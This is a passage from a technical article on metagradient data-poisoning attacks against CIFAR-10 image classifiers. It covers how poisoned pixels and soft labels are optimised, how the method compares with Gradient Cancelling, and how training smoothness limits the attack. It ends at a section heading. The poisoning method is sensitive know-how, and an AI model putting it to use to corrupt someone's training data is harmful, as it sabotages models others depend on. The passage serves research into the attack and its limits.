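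In the two-step example, where the metagradient was −0.551 for the input $x$ and −0.308 for the label $y$, a signed step of 0.1 moves $x$ from 1 to 0.9 and $y$ from 2 to 1.9. The linear approximation gives a rise of 0.086 in the validation loss, and the actual rise after retraining is 0.085. A step proportional to the metagradient that also moves $x$ by 0.1 moves $y$ by only 0.056, for a predicted rise of 0.072.

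The drawback of using only the sign is that it discards information about which slopes are reliable. If a pixel's slope is nearly zero, its sign is mostly noise, yet the pixel moves as far as one that matters. Over many iterations, the noisy pixels tend to move back and forth while the others keep moving in one direction. The method also changes about three million numbers at once, so the straight-line prediction has to hold for a large joint movement. It held in the example because the example is tiny and nearly linear, but it may not hold for a deep network. This is why the smoothness of training matters so much to this attack.

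### What happened on CIFAR-10

In the main experiment, Engstrom and colleagues attacked a ResNet-9, a small nine-layer convolutional network that they had modified so that its training responded smoothly to changes in the data. The network reached 92.4% accuracy on the 10,000 test images when trained without poison, and about 78% when 1,000 of its 40,000 training images were poisoned.

The paper's main text describes 12 epochs of training, but the settings table in the appendix gives 18. Each poisoned image therefore took part in either 12 or 18 training steps per run. The difference probably does not affect the main conclusion, but anyone repeating the experiment would have to find out which number is correct.

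The network's wrong answers on the 10,000 test images rose from about 760 to about 2,200. Chance does not explain the increase, since the sampling error is less than one percentage point either way. The loss of 1,000 clean images, only one in forty, does not explain it either. Accuracy fell by more than 14 points, but it would have fallen by at most 2.5 if each poisoned image could spoil no more than its own share of the data.

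Raising the validation loss did not guarantee this result. The loss has no upper limit, and a single image adds 13.8 to the total if the model assigns its correct class a probability of one in a million. An attack could in principle raise the average loss through a few very confident mistakes and barely change accuracy. Here the damage spread over a substantial part of the test set, which the attacker had never used.

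### The poisoned images and their labels

Every poisoned example starts as a normal CIFAR-10 photograph, and the loop gradually changes its pixels. With a step size of, say, 0.01, a pixel that moves in the same direction a hundred times can go from black to full brightness.

The attacker can use labels to greatly increase an image's effect on training. With the usual cross-entropy loss, an image with label probabilities $y_c$ has the loss $-\sum_c y_c \log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability the model gives to class $c$. The image affects a training step through the differences $p_c - y_c$. If the model gives "cat" 0.99 and the label is "cat", the difference for "cat" has size 0.01 and the image hardly changes the parameters. If the label is "truck", the difference for "cat" is 0.99, about a hundred times as large, and the image keeps changing the parameters until the network has memorised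 it.

The loss is also linear in the label, which makes the metagradient for a label easy to interpret. In the notation of the backward recurrence, the contribution from one training step is

$$\frac{\alpha}{|B|}\; a_{t+1} \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_c(x;\theta_t)$$

More weight on class $c$ makes training push the model harder towards predicting $c$ for that image. The expression is positive when this push also makes the final model worse on validation images. The attacker can therefore look for the most harmful mixture of classes for each image, whereas someone who simply flips labels has to guess.

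### How bad is 78%?

Engstrom and colleagues compare this result with a single-layer network trained on clean data, which reaches 83%. By that comparison, the poison reduced the ResNet-9's accuracy by more than its depth had added. For the single-layer network, they cite *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2011), which argued that simple factors such as the number of hidden units may matter more than depth.

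The comparison with a single-layer network is rough, because the term covers quite different models. *Online Representation Learning with Single and Multi-layer Hebbian Networks for Image Classification* (2017) lists 79.6% accuracy for a single layer of 4,000 units whose features come from K-means, a simple clustering method, and 82.6% for a three-layer version. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) measured 84.2% to 85.6% for shallow models built on untrained, random features. The poisoned network was slightly worse than the single-layer K-means model and clearly worse than the random-feature models.

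Recht and colleagues also measured how much accuracy can fall without an attacker. They collected about 2,000 new pictures from the same sources as CIFAR-10, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and tested existing classifiers on them. The accuracy of standard ResNets fell from about 93% to about 85%. Switching to a careful but imperfect copy of the test set lowered accuracy by 8 points, while the poison lowered it by 14 on the original kind of images. The attack did serious damage, but the network still classified almost four out of five images correctly, compared with the one in ten expected from guessing.

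### Gradient Cancelling, the earlier method

Engstrom and colleagues used Gradient Cancelling, an attack that Lu and colleagues published in 2023, as their baseline. It avoids differentiating through training. The attacker first picks a set of bad parameters $w$, for instance by directly overwriting a trained model's parameters until its accuracy collapses, and then looks for data that would make training settle at $w$.

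Training settles where the average gradient is zero. At a bad $w$ the clean data's average gradient, $g_{\text{clean}}$, is not zero, because the clean data pull the model back towards better parameters. The poison has to cancel that pull. If $\varepsilon_d$ is the number of poisoned examples per clean one, the condition is

$$g_{\text{clean}}(w) + \varepsilon_d\, g_{\text{poison}}(w) = 0$$

The attacker adjusts the poisoned images by gradient descent to bring the left side as close to zero as possible. Since $w$ stays fixed, the attacker doesn't have to repeat an inner training run, and each update takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient calculation, much less than the nested methods of the time required. But at a 3% budget, the average poisoned example must have a gradient 33 times as large as the clean average, pointing in exactly the opposite direction.

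Sometimes no data can do this. Logistic regression with two classes shows why. For a poisoned example, let $t$ be the model's score for the example's own label, so that a large positive $t$ means a confident agreement. The part of its gradient that lies along $w$ is

$$\frac{-t}{1+e^{t}}$$

To hold the model at $w$ against clean data that would shrink it, the poison needs this number to be strongly negative. Making the example more extreme increases $t$ in the numerator, but the model then fits the example so well that the denominator grows much faster. The expression never goes below about −0.28. Mislabelled examples do not help, since for negative $t$ the number is positive and the pull goes the wrong way. The poison budget therefore has to satisfy

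$$\varepsilon_d \;\ge\; \tau = \frac{\langle w,\, g_{\text{clean}}(w)\rangle}{0.28}$$

whenever the inner product on top is positive. Lu and colleagues call $w$ reachable if some poison can produce it. For linear two-class models whose inputs can take any value, the threshold $\tau$ is exact: above it suitable poison exists, and below it none does. Least-squares regression has no such barrier. Its gradients can be arbitrarily large in any direction, so a tiny amount of sufficiently extreme data can produce any parameters whatever.

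For neural networks, the condition is necessary, but a budget above the threshold does not guarantee that suitable poison exists. The strict threshold for ten classes is about a quarter of the two-class one, but Lu and colleagues report the two-class value for their networks because it predicted their experimental results better. Xu and colleagues later also derived a lower bound on the budget for targeted attacks.

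Lu and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 that scored 94.95% on clean data. Overwriting the model's parameters with their target parameters lowered its accuracy by 21.69 percentage points. The two-class threshold for those target parameters was 1.29, or 129 poisoned images per 100 clean ones. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy were lost after retraining on poisoned data, alongside the result of their 2022 attack.

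| Poisoned images per 100 clean | Gradient Cancelling | 2022 attack |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.73 | 5.54 |
| 10 | 16.40 | 6.28 |
| 100 | 18.33 | 17.21 |
| 129 | 19.98 | not reported |

The 3% budget was far below even the strict threshold, so the attack could not reach the target, but it still did more than half of the target's damage.

The choice of target also makes a big difference. Halving the parameters of a linear classifier makes it less confident without changing its predictions, and the less confident version is easier to reach. When Lu and colleagues halved their target for logistic regression on MNIST, the threshold fell from 1.15 to 0.54 and the damage at a 3% budget rose from 22.97 to 44.11 points. An attacker using Gradient Cancelling has to choose the target before searching for poison. The metagradient attack needs no target because it directly increases the validation loss.

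### An order of magnitude better?

In Engstrom and colleagues' experiment, Gradient Cancelling lowered accuracy by less than one point, while metagradients lowered it by about 14. Chen (2025), one of the co-authors, calls this an order-of-magnitude improvement in the thesis *Metagradient Descent*. But Lu and colleagues had reported a drop of 13.73 points for Gradient Cancelling with a slightly larger budget, which is almost the same as the new attack's result.

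Engstrom and colleagues attribute the gap to their requirement that poisoned pixels stay between 0 and 1. The requirement is reasonable because an image file cannot store a pixel brighter than white, so poison that depends on such pixels could reach the victim only as raw numbers. It also hampers Gradient Cancelling, which needs very large gradients from a few examples and can get them from extreme inputs.

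The effect of the restriction is harder to estimate. Lu and colleagues tested it on MNIST by clipping their poison to the range of the clean images. At a 3% budget, the damage to a convolutional network fell from 9.55 to 5.87 points, and the damage to logistic regression fell by half. A similar reduction on CIFAR-10 would leave about 7 or 8 points of damage, much more than in the new experiment. Clipping may weaken the attack more on colour photographs than on digits, but other differences between the two studies probably contributed to the gap.

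One difference is the length of training. Lu and colleagues trained their victims until convergence, which suits a method that creates a point where the parameters stop changing. A run of 12 or 18 epochs may end before the model reaches that point, or head towards a different one from the start. The metagradient attack avoids this problem because it optimises for the model that the fixed number of steps produces. The network was also different, and Lu and colleagues added their poison to an intact training set, whereas Engstrom and colleagues replaced images. That last difference seems minor, because on MNIST replacement raised the damage from Gradient Cancelling by a quarter of a point at most.

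Lu and colleagues changed only the images in their experiments, although they note that their method could also change labels. The metagradient attack changed both, so part of its lead over the published clipped results may come from changing the labels rather than from a better gradient.

The ratio is also fragile because its denominator is small. With a baseline of 0.9 points the new attack is 16 times as strong, and with 0.4 points it is 36 times as strong, even though the two baselines differ by only about the test set's sampling error. It is fair to conclude that metagradients did far more damage under one training procedure with valid pixels, but they have not been shown to beat the strongest published version of the older attack by anything like a factor of ten.

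### One dataset, one network, one budget

A single success is enough to show that a few per cent of valid images can have a large effect on a deep network. Because gradient ascent can stop at a local peak, 14 points is a lower limit on the effect 1,000 images could have on this network.

The experiment is a much weaker guide to other models. The pictures are tiny, and the attacker could run the victim's exact training procedure. When Engstrom and colleagues put the same poison into a standard version of the training, accuracy fell less, to 82.6%. They also tested only one budget, so the experiment doesn't show how the damage changes with the amount of poison. The older attack's damage rose by less than three points when its budget increased from 3% to 10%, but nobody knows whether the damage from metagradient poison levels off in the same way, or how little of it would still cause noticeable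 harm.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the CIFAR-10 result, or a stronger accuracy-degrading attack on that dataset at a similar budget. Other researchers do use REPLAY. *GUILD* (2026), for example, applies it to measure how each recorded demonstration affects a policy that learns by imitation. The newer accuracy-degrading attacks address other problems. *Let the Neurons Die* includes one that builds poisoned samples by gradient inversion, a way of constructing inputs that produce a desired gradient. The accuracy losses it caused remained substantial after five epochs, but only on MNIST.

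*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* describes the attack closest in method to the CIFAR-10 attack. It targets models that predict a number, including deep networks, and moves poisoned points along the gradient of the validation loss. It also has a second objective, which the CIFAR-10 attack lacks, to keep the points hard to detect. The reasoning is that a victim who notices the poison may throw away the whole training set, so an attacker may do better with many slightly altered points than with a few extreme ones.

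An experiment from another field supports the idea that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size. *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses poisoning as a defence. The operator of an industrial control system distorts its signals so that an eavesdropper cannot learn an accurate model of it. The researchers compared gradient-based distortion with random noise of the same strength, training 30 new networks from independent random seeds. Among the networks they kept for the analysis, the gradient-based distortion consistently caused larger worst-case errors than the noise, and the gap generally widened as the distortion grew.

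## Why a correct gradient can mislead, and how smoothness is measured

Even an exact gradient is a good guide for a step only if the slope stays roughly the same over the length of the step. Consider the function

$$f(z) = z + 0.1\sin(100z)$$

From a distance, this function looks like a straight line of slope 1 with a small ripple. But its exact slope is $1 + 10\cos(100z)$, which swings between −9 and 11 and is negative at about 47% of points.

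Suppose an attacker starts at $z = 0.03$ and tries to raise $f$ with signed steps of 0.5. The slope there is −8.9, so the attacker decreases $z$. The next six steps also decrease $z$, and $f$ falls from 0.04 to −3.57. The search then alternates forever between $z = -3.47$ and $z = -2.97$, even though every gradient is exact. A crude comparison of $f(0.03)$ with $f(0.53)$ would have given a slope of 1.05 and the right direction, but it is impractical for three million pixel values.

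### Smoothness and the gain from one step

Optimisation theory describes this problem with a number $\beta$ that limits how fast the gradient can change. A function is $\beta$-smooth if

$$\|\nabla f(z) - \nabla f(z')\| \le \beta\,\|z - z'\|$$

for all pairs of points. For a function with second derivatives, this means that its curvature never exceeds $\beta$ in size in any direction. The rippled line has $\beta = 1000$. Smoothness has nothing to do with how steep a function is, and the very steep line $1000z$ has $\beta = 0$.

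A bound on $\beta$ guarantees progress if the step is short enough. The change in $f$ over a step $s$ is the slope added up along the way:

$$f(z+s) - f(z) = \int_0^1 \nabla f(z+us)\cdot s\;du$$

After a fraction $u$ of the step, the gradient can differ from its starting value by at most $\beta u\|s\|$. In the worst case the whole difference works against the attacker, which leaves

$$f(z+s) \ge f(z) + \nabla f(z)\cdot s - \frac{\beta}{2}\|s\|^2$$

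The second term on the right is the rise that the gradient predicts, and the last is the most that curvature can take away. The step $s = \nabla f(z)/\beta$ makes the right-hand side as large as possible:

$$f\Big(z + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\nabla f(z)\Big) \ge f(z) + \frac{1}{2\beta}\|\nabla f(z)\|^2$$

On the rippled line at $z = 0.03$, this step is 0.0089 long, the guaranteed gain is 0.040, and the actual gain is 0.063. But the step still goes left, and more such steps only take the attacker to the top of the nearest ripple, where $f$ is 0.116. A large $\beta$ therefore forces the attacker to take tiny steps, which can leave the attacker stuck on small features of the function.

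The poisoning attack moves every number by the same amount $\eta$, so it needs a different bound. Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux (2020), in *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent*, measure the length of a step by its largest single change and the change in the gradient by the sum of absolute changes:

$$\|\nabla f(z) - \nabla f(z')\|_1 \le L_\infty\,\|z - z'\|_\infty$$

If $g$ is the gradient, their result for descent, turned round for ascent, is

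$$f\big(z + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\big) \ge f(z) + \eta\,\|g\|_1 - \frac{\eta^2}{2}L_\infty$$

A signed step is guaranteed to raise the loss if $\eta$ is smaller than $2\|g\|_1/L_\infty$. Half that value gives the largest guaranteed gain, $\|g\|_1^2/(2L_\infty)$. The attack keeps $\eta$ fixed, so the guarantee fails near a peak, where $\|g\|_1$ becomes so small that the limit drops below $\eta$.

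$L_\infty$ can be anywhere between $\beta$ and $n\beta$ for $n$ adjustable numbers, and the attack adjusts about three million. A value near the top of that range could badly hurt the attack, but $\|g\|_1^2$ can also be up to $n$ times as large as $\|g\|^2$, so the two effects may cancel. Balles and colleagues find that signed steps do well when changing one number has little effect on the slopes of the others, and when a few directions have much higher curvature than the rest. They note that both conditions are common when the numbers are a network's parameters, but training pixels may behave differently.

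### How training multiplies small changes

The backward recurrence for the metagradient multiplies by one derivative for each training step. Written out in full, it is

$$a_t = a_T\;\frac{\partial h_{T-1}}{\partial s_{T-1}}\;\frac{\partial h_{T-2}}{\partial s_{T-2}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial s_t}$$

The effect of an early change on the final loss therefore depends on a product of up to thousands of factors. For a quadratic loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\theta^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature, one step of gradient descent is

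$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\alpha\lambda)\,\theta_t$$

so $T$ steps multiply an early change by $(1-\alpha\lambda)^T$. If $\alpha\lambda$ lies between 0 and 2, the factor is smaller than 1 in size and the change fades. If $\alpha\lambda$ is above 2, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. The factor also exceeds 1 wherever the loss curves downwards, because $\lambda$ is then negative. Neural networks have such regions.

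Even a growth factor slightly above 1 compounds quickly over many training steps. The settings table for the CIFAR-10 attack lists batches of 250 images and 18 epochs, which makes 2,880 steps. A factor of 1.01 at every step would magnify an early change by almost three trillion. With a factor of about 1.03, the magnification would exceed the largest number the 32-bit format can hold, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, and the computer would record it as infinity.

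The data can determine which side of the threshold a run falls on. In the one-weight model of the two-step example, the curvature is $x^2$ and the learning rate is 0.1, so the threshold is at $x \approx 4.47$. The table gives the factor by which 100 steps multiply the weight's distance from the minimum.

| Input $x$ | Factor per step | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | −0.936 | 0.0013 |
| 4.5 | −1.025 | 12 |
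| 4.6 | −1.116 | 58,000 |

A change of 0.2 in one training input turns a successful run into one that fails. No CIFAR-10 pixel can be as large as that input, but the curvature of a deep network's loss depends on its parameters as well as its inputs, and both change when the attacker edits the data.

Large factors make the metagradient large, but roughness depends on how quickly the metagradient changes, which the second derivative measures. If each step multiplies by $r$ and the poison changes $r$, the product over $T$ steps is $r^T$. Its first derivative with respect to $r$ is $Tr^{T-1}$ and its second is $T(T-1)r^{T-2}$. The second is larger than the first by a factor of $(T-1)/r$, so over 2,880 steps the slope can change very quickly even if $r$ is close to 1.

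Training that converges is safer in the long run, but the derivative can still grow early on. With $r = 0.9$, the distance to the minimum shrinks at every step, but its derivative $T \cdot 0.9^{T-1}$ grows from 1 to 3.9 over the first nine steps before it starts to fall. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (2026) studies this behaviour in general, where the error in the derivative can increase at first even while the algorithm gets steadily closer to its solution.

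Zhang, Li and Giannakis (2025), in *Learnable Loss Geometries with Mirror Descent for Scalable and Convergent Meta-Learning*, published an explicit bound. In meta-learning, researchers optimise something shared between tasks, such as the starting parameters, so that a model can learn each new task in a few steps. For plain gradient descent over $K$ steps, their bound on the smoothness constant with respect to the starting parameters reduces to

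$$\beta \le \gamma^{2K}G + \gamma^K(\gamma^K - 1)\,\frac{H}{G}\,\|g\|, \qquad \gamma = 1+\alpha G$$

$G$ is an upper bound on the curvature of the training and validation losses, and $H$ is an upper bound on how fast that curvature changes. $g$ is the gradient of the validation loss at the end of training. With several tasks, $\|g\|$ is an average over them. With $\alpha G = 0.1$, the factor $\gamma^{2K}$ is 2.6 after five steps and about 190 million after a hundred.

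This bound is a worst case and can be far too pessimistic. It assumes that every step multiplies a change by $1+\alpha G$. In the two-step example, $\alpha G = 0.1$, so the assumed factor is 1.1, but the actual factor is 0.9. The bound also covers changes to the starting parameters, whereas a training image enters the calculation again in every epoch. It does show that smooth losses alone do not make a long training run usefully smooth.

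### Chaos and the edge of stability

Developers usually prefer large learning rates, which train faster, though they would have little to worry about if they always trained well below the threshold $\alpha\lambda = 2$. When gradient descent uses the whole training set at each step, the sharpest curvature of a neural network's loss also tends to rise until it is close to $2/\alpha$ and stay there, which researchers call the edge of stability. Just past that point, gradient descent would diverge on a quadratic, but it often continues on a network because the curvature changes as the parameters move. It then passes through steps that magnify small differences.

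If such steps dominate, training is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow into large ones by the end. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) reports that training changes from regular to chaotic as the learning rate increases. In *Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021), Metz, Freeman and colleagues found the same kind of problem in robot simulations, in models of packed disks and in learned optimisers, which are small neural networks that replace the usual formula for updating parameters. They trained small networks on MNIST with a learned optimiser, using a fixed batch of data and no randomness, and plotted the resulting loss as they changed the optimiser's parameters. The curve was smooth for short runs, but for longer runs smooth stretches alternated with very jagged ones.

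Averaging can smooth the loss curve without making its gradient easy to estimate. When Metz and colleagues averaged the loss over small random shifts of the optimiser's parameters, the jagged curve became smooth, but the gradients of the individual runs still varied enormously. At some settings, their variance grew exponentially with the number of steps. An attacker who draws new random choices in every iteration can face the same problem. If the noise in each metagradient is a thousand times as large as the signal, the attacker must average about a million runs to reduce the noise to the size of the signal. Methods that use only the loss values of randomly shifted runs avoid the exploding product, but they become less effective as the number of adjustable values grows.

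In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) trained a network with one hidden layer of 16 units over a fine grid of learning rates, varying the rate for each of its two layers, and recorded whether each run converged or diverged. In the basic version, each run took 500 steps on 272 random examples. The border between the two regions was fractal, with each enlargement revealing new detail across more than ten orders of magnitude. It was also fractal with a different activation function, with small batches, and with a single training example. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), which looks for similar borders in transformers, reports that the estimated fractal dimensions of Sohl-Dickstein's borders ranged from 1.17 to 1.98. An ordinary curve has dimension 1, and a border with dimension close to 2 nearly fills the area around it.

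This can happen even with a simple loss. Liu (2024), in *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity*, added a cosine ripple to a quadratic and ran gradient descent on it. The border became fractal once the ripple was strong enough to make the loss non-convex.

These experiments varied learning rates and starting values, so they do not show that a network's response to its training images is fractal. Sohl-Dickstein also saw the fractal structure only at the border between success and failure, and part of that border is not fractal, because the problem is linear regression when only the last layer trains. But the best settings usually lie near the edge of instability, so a developer who tunes a network for speed and accuracy may end up close to the region where metagradients are least reliable.

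### A single kink can reverse the answer

Training can also be rough without being chaotic. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Such a unit has a kink at zero, and a tiny difference in the starting point of training may shift when it switches on by a step.

Li, Zhou and Yan (2026), in *Branch Geometry and Finite-Radius Sensitivity of Hard-ReLU Training*, analyzed a case with one parameter and 204 training steps. They compared starting values 0.0015 below and above a base value and calculated the difference in final loss per unit of distance. The exact derivative at the base value predicts −0.12, so the higher start should give the lower loss. The actual runs give +0.75, so the lower start does. The ReLU unit switches on at step 73 from the lower start, but at step 72 from the base value and the higher start. This one-step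 difference changes the final parameter by more than the derivative predicts for the whole change in starting value. The derivative doesn't include this effect because a small enough change in starting value doesn't alter the step at which the unit switches on.

The right way to predict the outcome depends on the size of the change. The exact derivative works if the change is so small that every unit still switches at the same step. Li and colleagues show that for changes about as large as the learning rate, predicting the outcome requires working out the switching steps separately for each change. For changes that are small overall but much larger than the learning rate, the derivative of an idealised training process with infinitely small steps is accurate. An attacker changes each pixel by a finite amount, so a derivative that is accurate only for much smaller changes is of little use.

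### What ordinary training runs gave

Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training routines and got metagradients that were often infinite and generally did not help the optimisation. A signed step can use an infinite slope if its sign is known, but adding positive and negative infinity gives no valid number. Even when the sign is known, it may not mean much.

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, studied this failure in more detail in a language model with 86 million parameters that learned arithmetic from scratch. They used metagradients to score blocks of training text by how much removing them would change the loss on held-out problems. The running metagradient grew by 0.4–0.5% with each step backward through training. At that rate, a number that starts at 1 passes the 32-bit floating-point limit after roughly 18,000 to 22,000 steps. The run had 30,518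 steps, and 44.7% of the scores were infinite or invalid.

They then limited the size of the running metagradient at each step, which made every score finite, but the scores still barely predicted the results of retraining. The rank correlation between the two was 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another. With only 12 retrained models per run, neither correlation was distinguishable from chance.

The predictions also failed long before the numbers overflowed. Over stretches of 25 training steps with large batches, the correlation was between 0.90 and 0.99. With 400 steps it was −0.08, even though a change growing at the full run's rate would become only five to seven times larger over those steps. Lee and colleagues changed the batch size along with the number of steps, so the length of the run may not be the only cause. They also removed whole blocks of text, a larger change than slightly adjusting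 some pixels. Even so, the result suggests that rapidly changing slopes do more harm than overflow. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) likewise identifies the learning rate and the length of training as the two factors that control the error from linear approximation, though it analyzes approximate methods, not exact metagradients.

Ilyas and Engstrom suggest considering how much a model's output changes when one training example is given slightly more weight. If training is smooth, doubling the extra weight should roughly double the change in output. If the change doesn't roughly double, no method that adds up the separate effects of individual examples can predict the effect of a larger change.

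### Two definitions of metasmoothness

Measuring $\beta$ directly for a training run would mean comparing gradients at every possible pair of datasets. It would also be unclear whether a disagreement came from rough training or from numerical errors in the metagradients. Engstrom and colleagues therefore use a measure that needs only three training runs and no metagradients. They choose a direction $v$ in which to change the data and a small step $h$, and estimate the slope from two runs:

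$$\Delta_f(z) = \frac{f(z+hv) - f(z)}{h}$$

A third run, at $z+2hv$, gives the slope over the next stretch. The metasmoothness of $f$ at $z$ towards $v$ is the change between the two slopes, divided by $h$:

$$S = \left|\frac{\Delta_f(z+hv) - \Delta_f(z)}{h}\right| = \frac{|f(z+2hv) - 2f(z+hv) + f(z)|}{h^2}$$

This is a finite-difference estimate of the second derivative, so despite the name, a lower value means smoother training. If $f$ is $\beta$-smooth and $v$ has length 1, $S$ cannot exceed $\beta$. A high value therefore proves that training is rough, but training with a low value in one direction may still be rough in others. All three runs must use the same random choices, or differences between seeds will affect the measurement.

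The value is hard to interpret because nobody knows in advance whether 200, for example, is large. It also depends on the loss, but an attacker or developer may want to compare training procedures before choosing a goal. Engstrom and colleagues therefore in practice use an "empirical" version based on the trained parameters.

Let $\theta_0$, $\theta_h$ and $\theta_{2h}$ be the parameters after training on the data at $z$, $z+hv$ and $z+2hv$. For each parameter $i$, the method checks whether it moved in the same direction both times, and weights the answer by its overall change $d_i = |\theta_{2h,i} - \theta_{0,i}|$:

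$$\hat S = \sum_i \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}\;\mathrm{sign}(\theta_{h,i}-\theta_{0,i})\;\mathrm{sign}(\theta_{2h,i}-\theta_{h,i})$$

The score lies between −1 and 1, and here a higher value means smoother training. Suppose three runs of a model with three parameters end at $(0,0,0)$, $(1,2,-1)$ and $(2,1,-3)$.

| Parameter | First change | Second change | Agreement | Overall change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
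| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 2 | 2/6 |
| 2 | +2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 3 | −1 | −2 | +1 | 3 | 3/6 |

The score is $2/6 - 1/6 + 3/6 = 4/6$, or about 0.67.

A score of 0 is what we would expect on average if training were so chaotic that the three runs ended at completely unrelated values. For any one parameter, the value at $z+hv$ would then lie between the other two a third of the time. Those cases count as agreement and are weighted by the full distance between the highest and lowest values. The other two thirds count as disagreement, but are weighted only by the distance between two neighbouring values, so on average the two contributions cancel exactly. Without the weights, the same training would score −1/3.

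### What the score can miss

The sign-agreement score detects reversals, which would send an attacker the wrong way. It does not measure the size of changes, so it misses changes in steepness, which make it hard to choose a step size. If every parameter moves by 1 in the first stretch and by 1,000 in the second, the score is a perfect 1, although the slope has changed a thousandfold. The second-derivative version would normally detect this if the change also showed up in the loss.

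The choice of $h$ can also hide roughness completely. The rippled line at the start of this section has a true $\beta$ of 1000, but the second-derivative measure at $z = 0$ gives very different values depending on $h$.

| $h$ | Measured $S$ at $z=0$ |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 774 |
| 0.0628 (one full ripple) | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.007 |

At the scale of $h = 0.5$, the function is almost perfectly straight. But REPLAY computes the exact slope, including the ripple, so an attacker could measure the function as smooth and then follow useless metagradients. A sensible $h$ would change each pixel by about as much as the attack does in one step, and a second measurement with a much smaller $h$ would help to reveal fine ripples. The attacker could also compare the slope from two training runs with the slope that the metagradient predicts in the same direction. This would reintroduce the numerical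 errors that the three-run method avoids, but the attack has to work despite those errors too.

The smallest $h$ in the table shows the weakness of testing at a single point. The ripple happens to have no curvature at $z = 0$, but its curvature is at its maximum at $z = 0.016$. Engstrom and colleagues measure the smoothness of CIFAR-10 training at the unaltered dataset. The attack starts there but moves away with every step. It also changes both pixels and labels, while the test changes only pixels. Training is not guaranteed to stay smooth around heavily altered images with mixed labels.

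They also test a single random direction, which gives each of the 3,072,000 pixel values its own random change. With so many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the metagradient, and typically only about 1/1,750 of its length lies along it. The test therefore measures roughly the average curvature over all directions. If a few directions are very rough and the attack follows them, the test will probably fail to detect that roughness. Metz and colleagues saw this with their learned optimiser. Many random directions gave flat, well-behaved curves, and they picked the jagged example from ten candidates. Testing along the signed metagradient would be more relevant to the attack, but it would require computing the metagradient first.

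Finally, parameters are only a stand-in for the loss. Networks with different parameters can make the same predictions. In a ReLU network, for example, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. Parameters may therefore change erratically while the validation loss responds smoothly, which makes the score too low. The score can also be too high if a few parameters that strongly affect the predictions behave erratically but are outweighed by millions of steadier ones.

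Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge that measuring smoothness in one direction at one point is a compromise, but they defend it because, in their tests, the score was a good predictor of how far gradient ascent could raise the validation loss.

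## Which training choices make training smoother, and whether that helps the attack

Computing the sign-agreement score takes only three training runs, so a researcher can compare many versions of a training procedure before attempting an attack. Engstrom and colleagues did this for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, looking for a version that scored well without losing much accuracy. Their metaparameters were changes to the pixels of 1,000 randomly chosen training images.

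### A grid of training procedures

They varied four things:

| Choice | Settings |
|---|---|
| Width of the layers, relative to the basic network | 1, 1.5, 2 |
| Batch size | 250, 500, 1,000 |
| Batch normalisation | before or after the activation function |
| Multiplier on the final outputs | 0.125, 0.5, 1 |

The full grid has 54 combinations and takes 162 training runs, fewer than a hundred-iteration attack takes. Standard procedures scored poorly. The scores ranged from around 0, the value expected of chaotic training, to around 0.5 for the smoothest networks. A score of 0.5 means that 75% of the parameters, weighted by how far they moved overall, went in the same direction both times, and the rest changed direction halfway.

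Wider layers, normalisation before the activation and smaller final outputs consistently raised the score, and batch size also affected it. Engstrom and colleagues found these changes by experiment, so the mechanisms suggested below are plausible, but nobody has tested them separately.

In a wider network, each channel contributes less to the output. The network can fit its data while each parameter moves only a short distance from its starting value. Over short distances it behaves almost like a linear model, so its response to a change in the data is closer to proportional. A ReLU unit that switches on a step early also has less effect, because it is one of many. However, doubling the width roughly quadruples the computation in most layers.

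The multiplier on the final outputs has a more exact explanation. Let $u$ be the network's raw outputs for an image, $c$ the multiplier, $p$ the predicted probabilities and $y$ the label. The loss then has these first and second derivatives:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u} = c\,(p-y), \qquad \frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial u^2} = c^2\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)$$

At the same probabilities, a multiplier of 0.125 cuts the gradient to 1/8 and the curvature to 1/64. This should keep $\alpha\lambda$, the product of learning rate and curvature, further below 2, the threshold above which training magnifies small changes. The network can regain its confidence by making $u$ larger, which undoes part of the benefit. A developer who raised the learning rate to compensate for the smaller gradient could lose the rest.

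Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each channel so that its values have mean 0 and variance 1 across the batch, then applies a learned scale and shift. *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) describes it as coming before the non-linearity, and training also turned out to be smoother with this placement. One possible reason is that a ReLU can output zero almost everywhere. Suppose a channel is 1 for one value in a thousand and 0 for the rest. Its standard deviation is about 0.032, so normalising after the activation turns the rare 1 into about 32. A small change to one image can then have a large effect. Normalising before the activation avoids this because the ReLU has not yet set the negative values to zero.

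Larger batches mean fewer steps for the same number of epochs. With 40,000 training images, 18 epochs take 2,880 steps at a batch size of 250 but only 720 at 1,000. If every step magnified a change by a factor of 1.01, the shorter run would magnify it about 1,300 times and the longer one almost three trillion times. But developers usually raise the learning rate along with the batch size, which has the opposite effect. Metagradients can be useful at both batch sizes. The poisoning attack used 250, and Ilyas and Engstrom used 1,000 in their tests of data removal.

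### Removing kinks from the network

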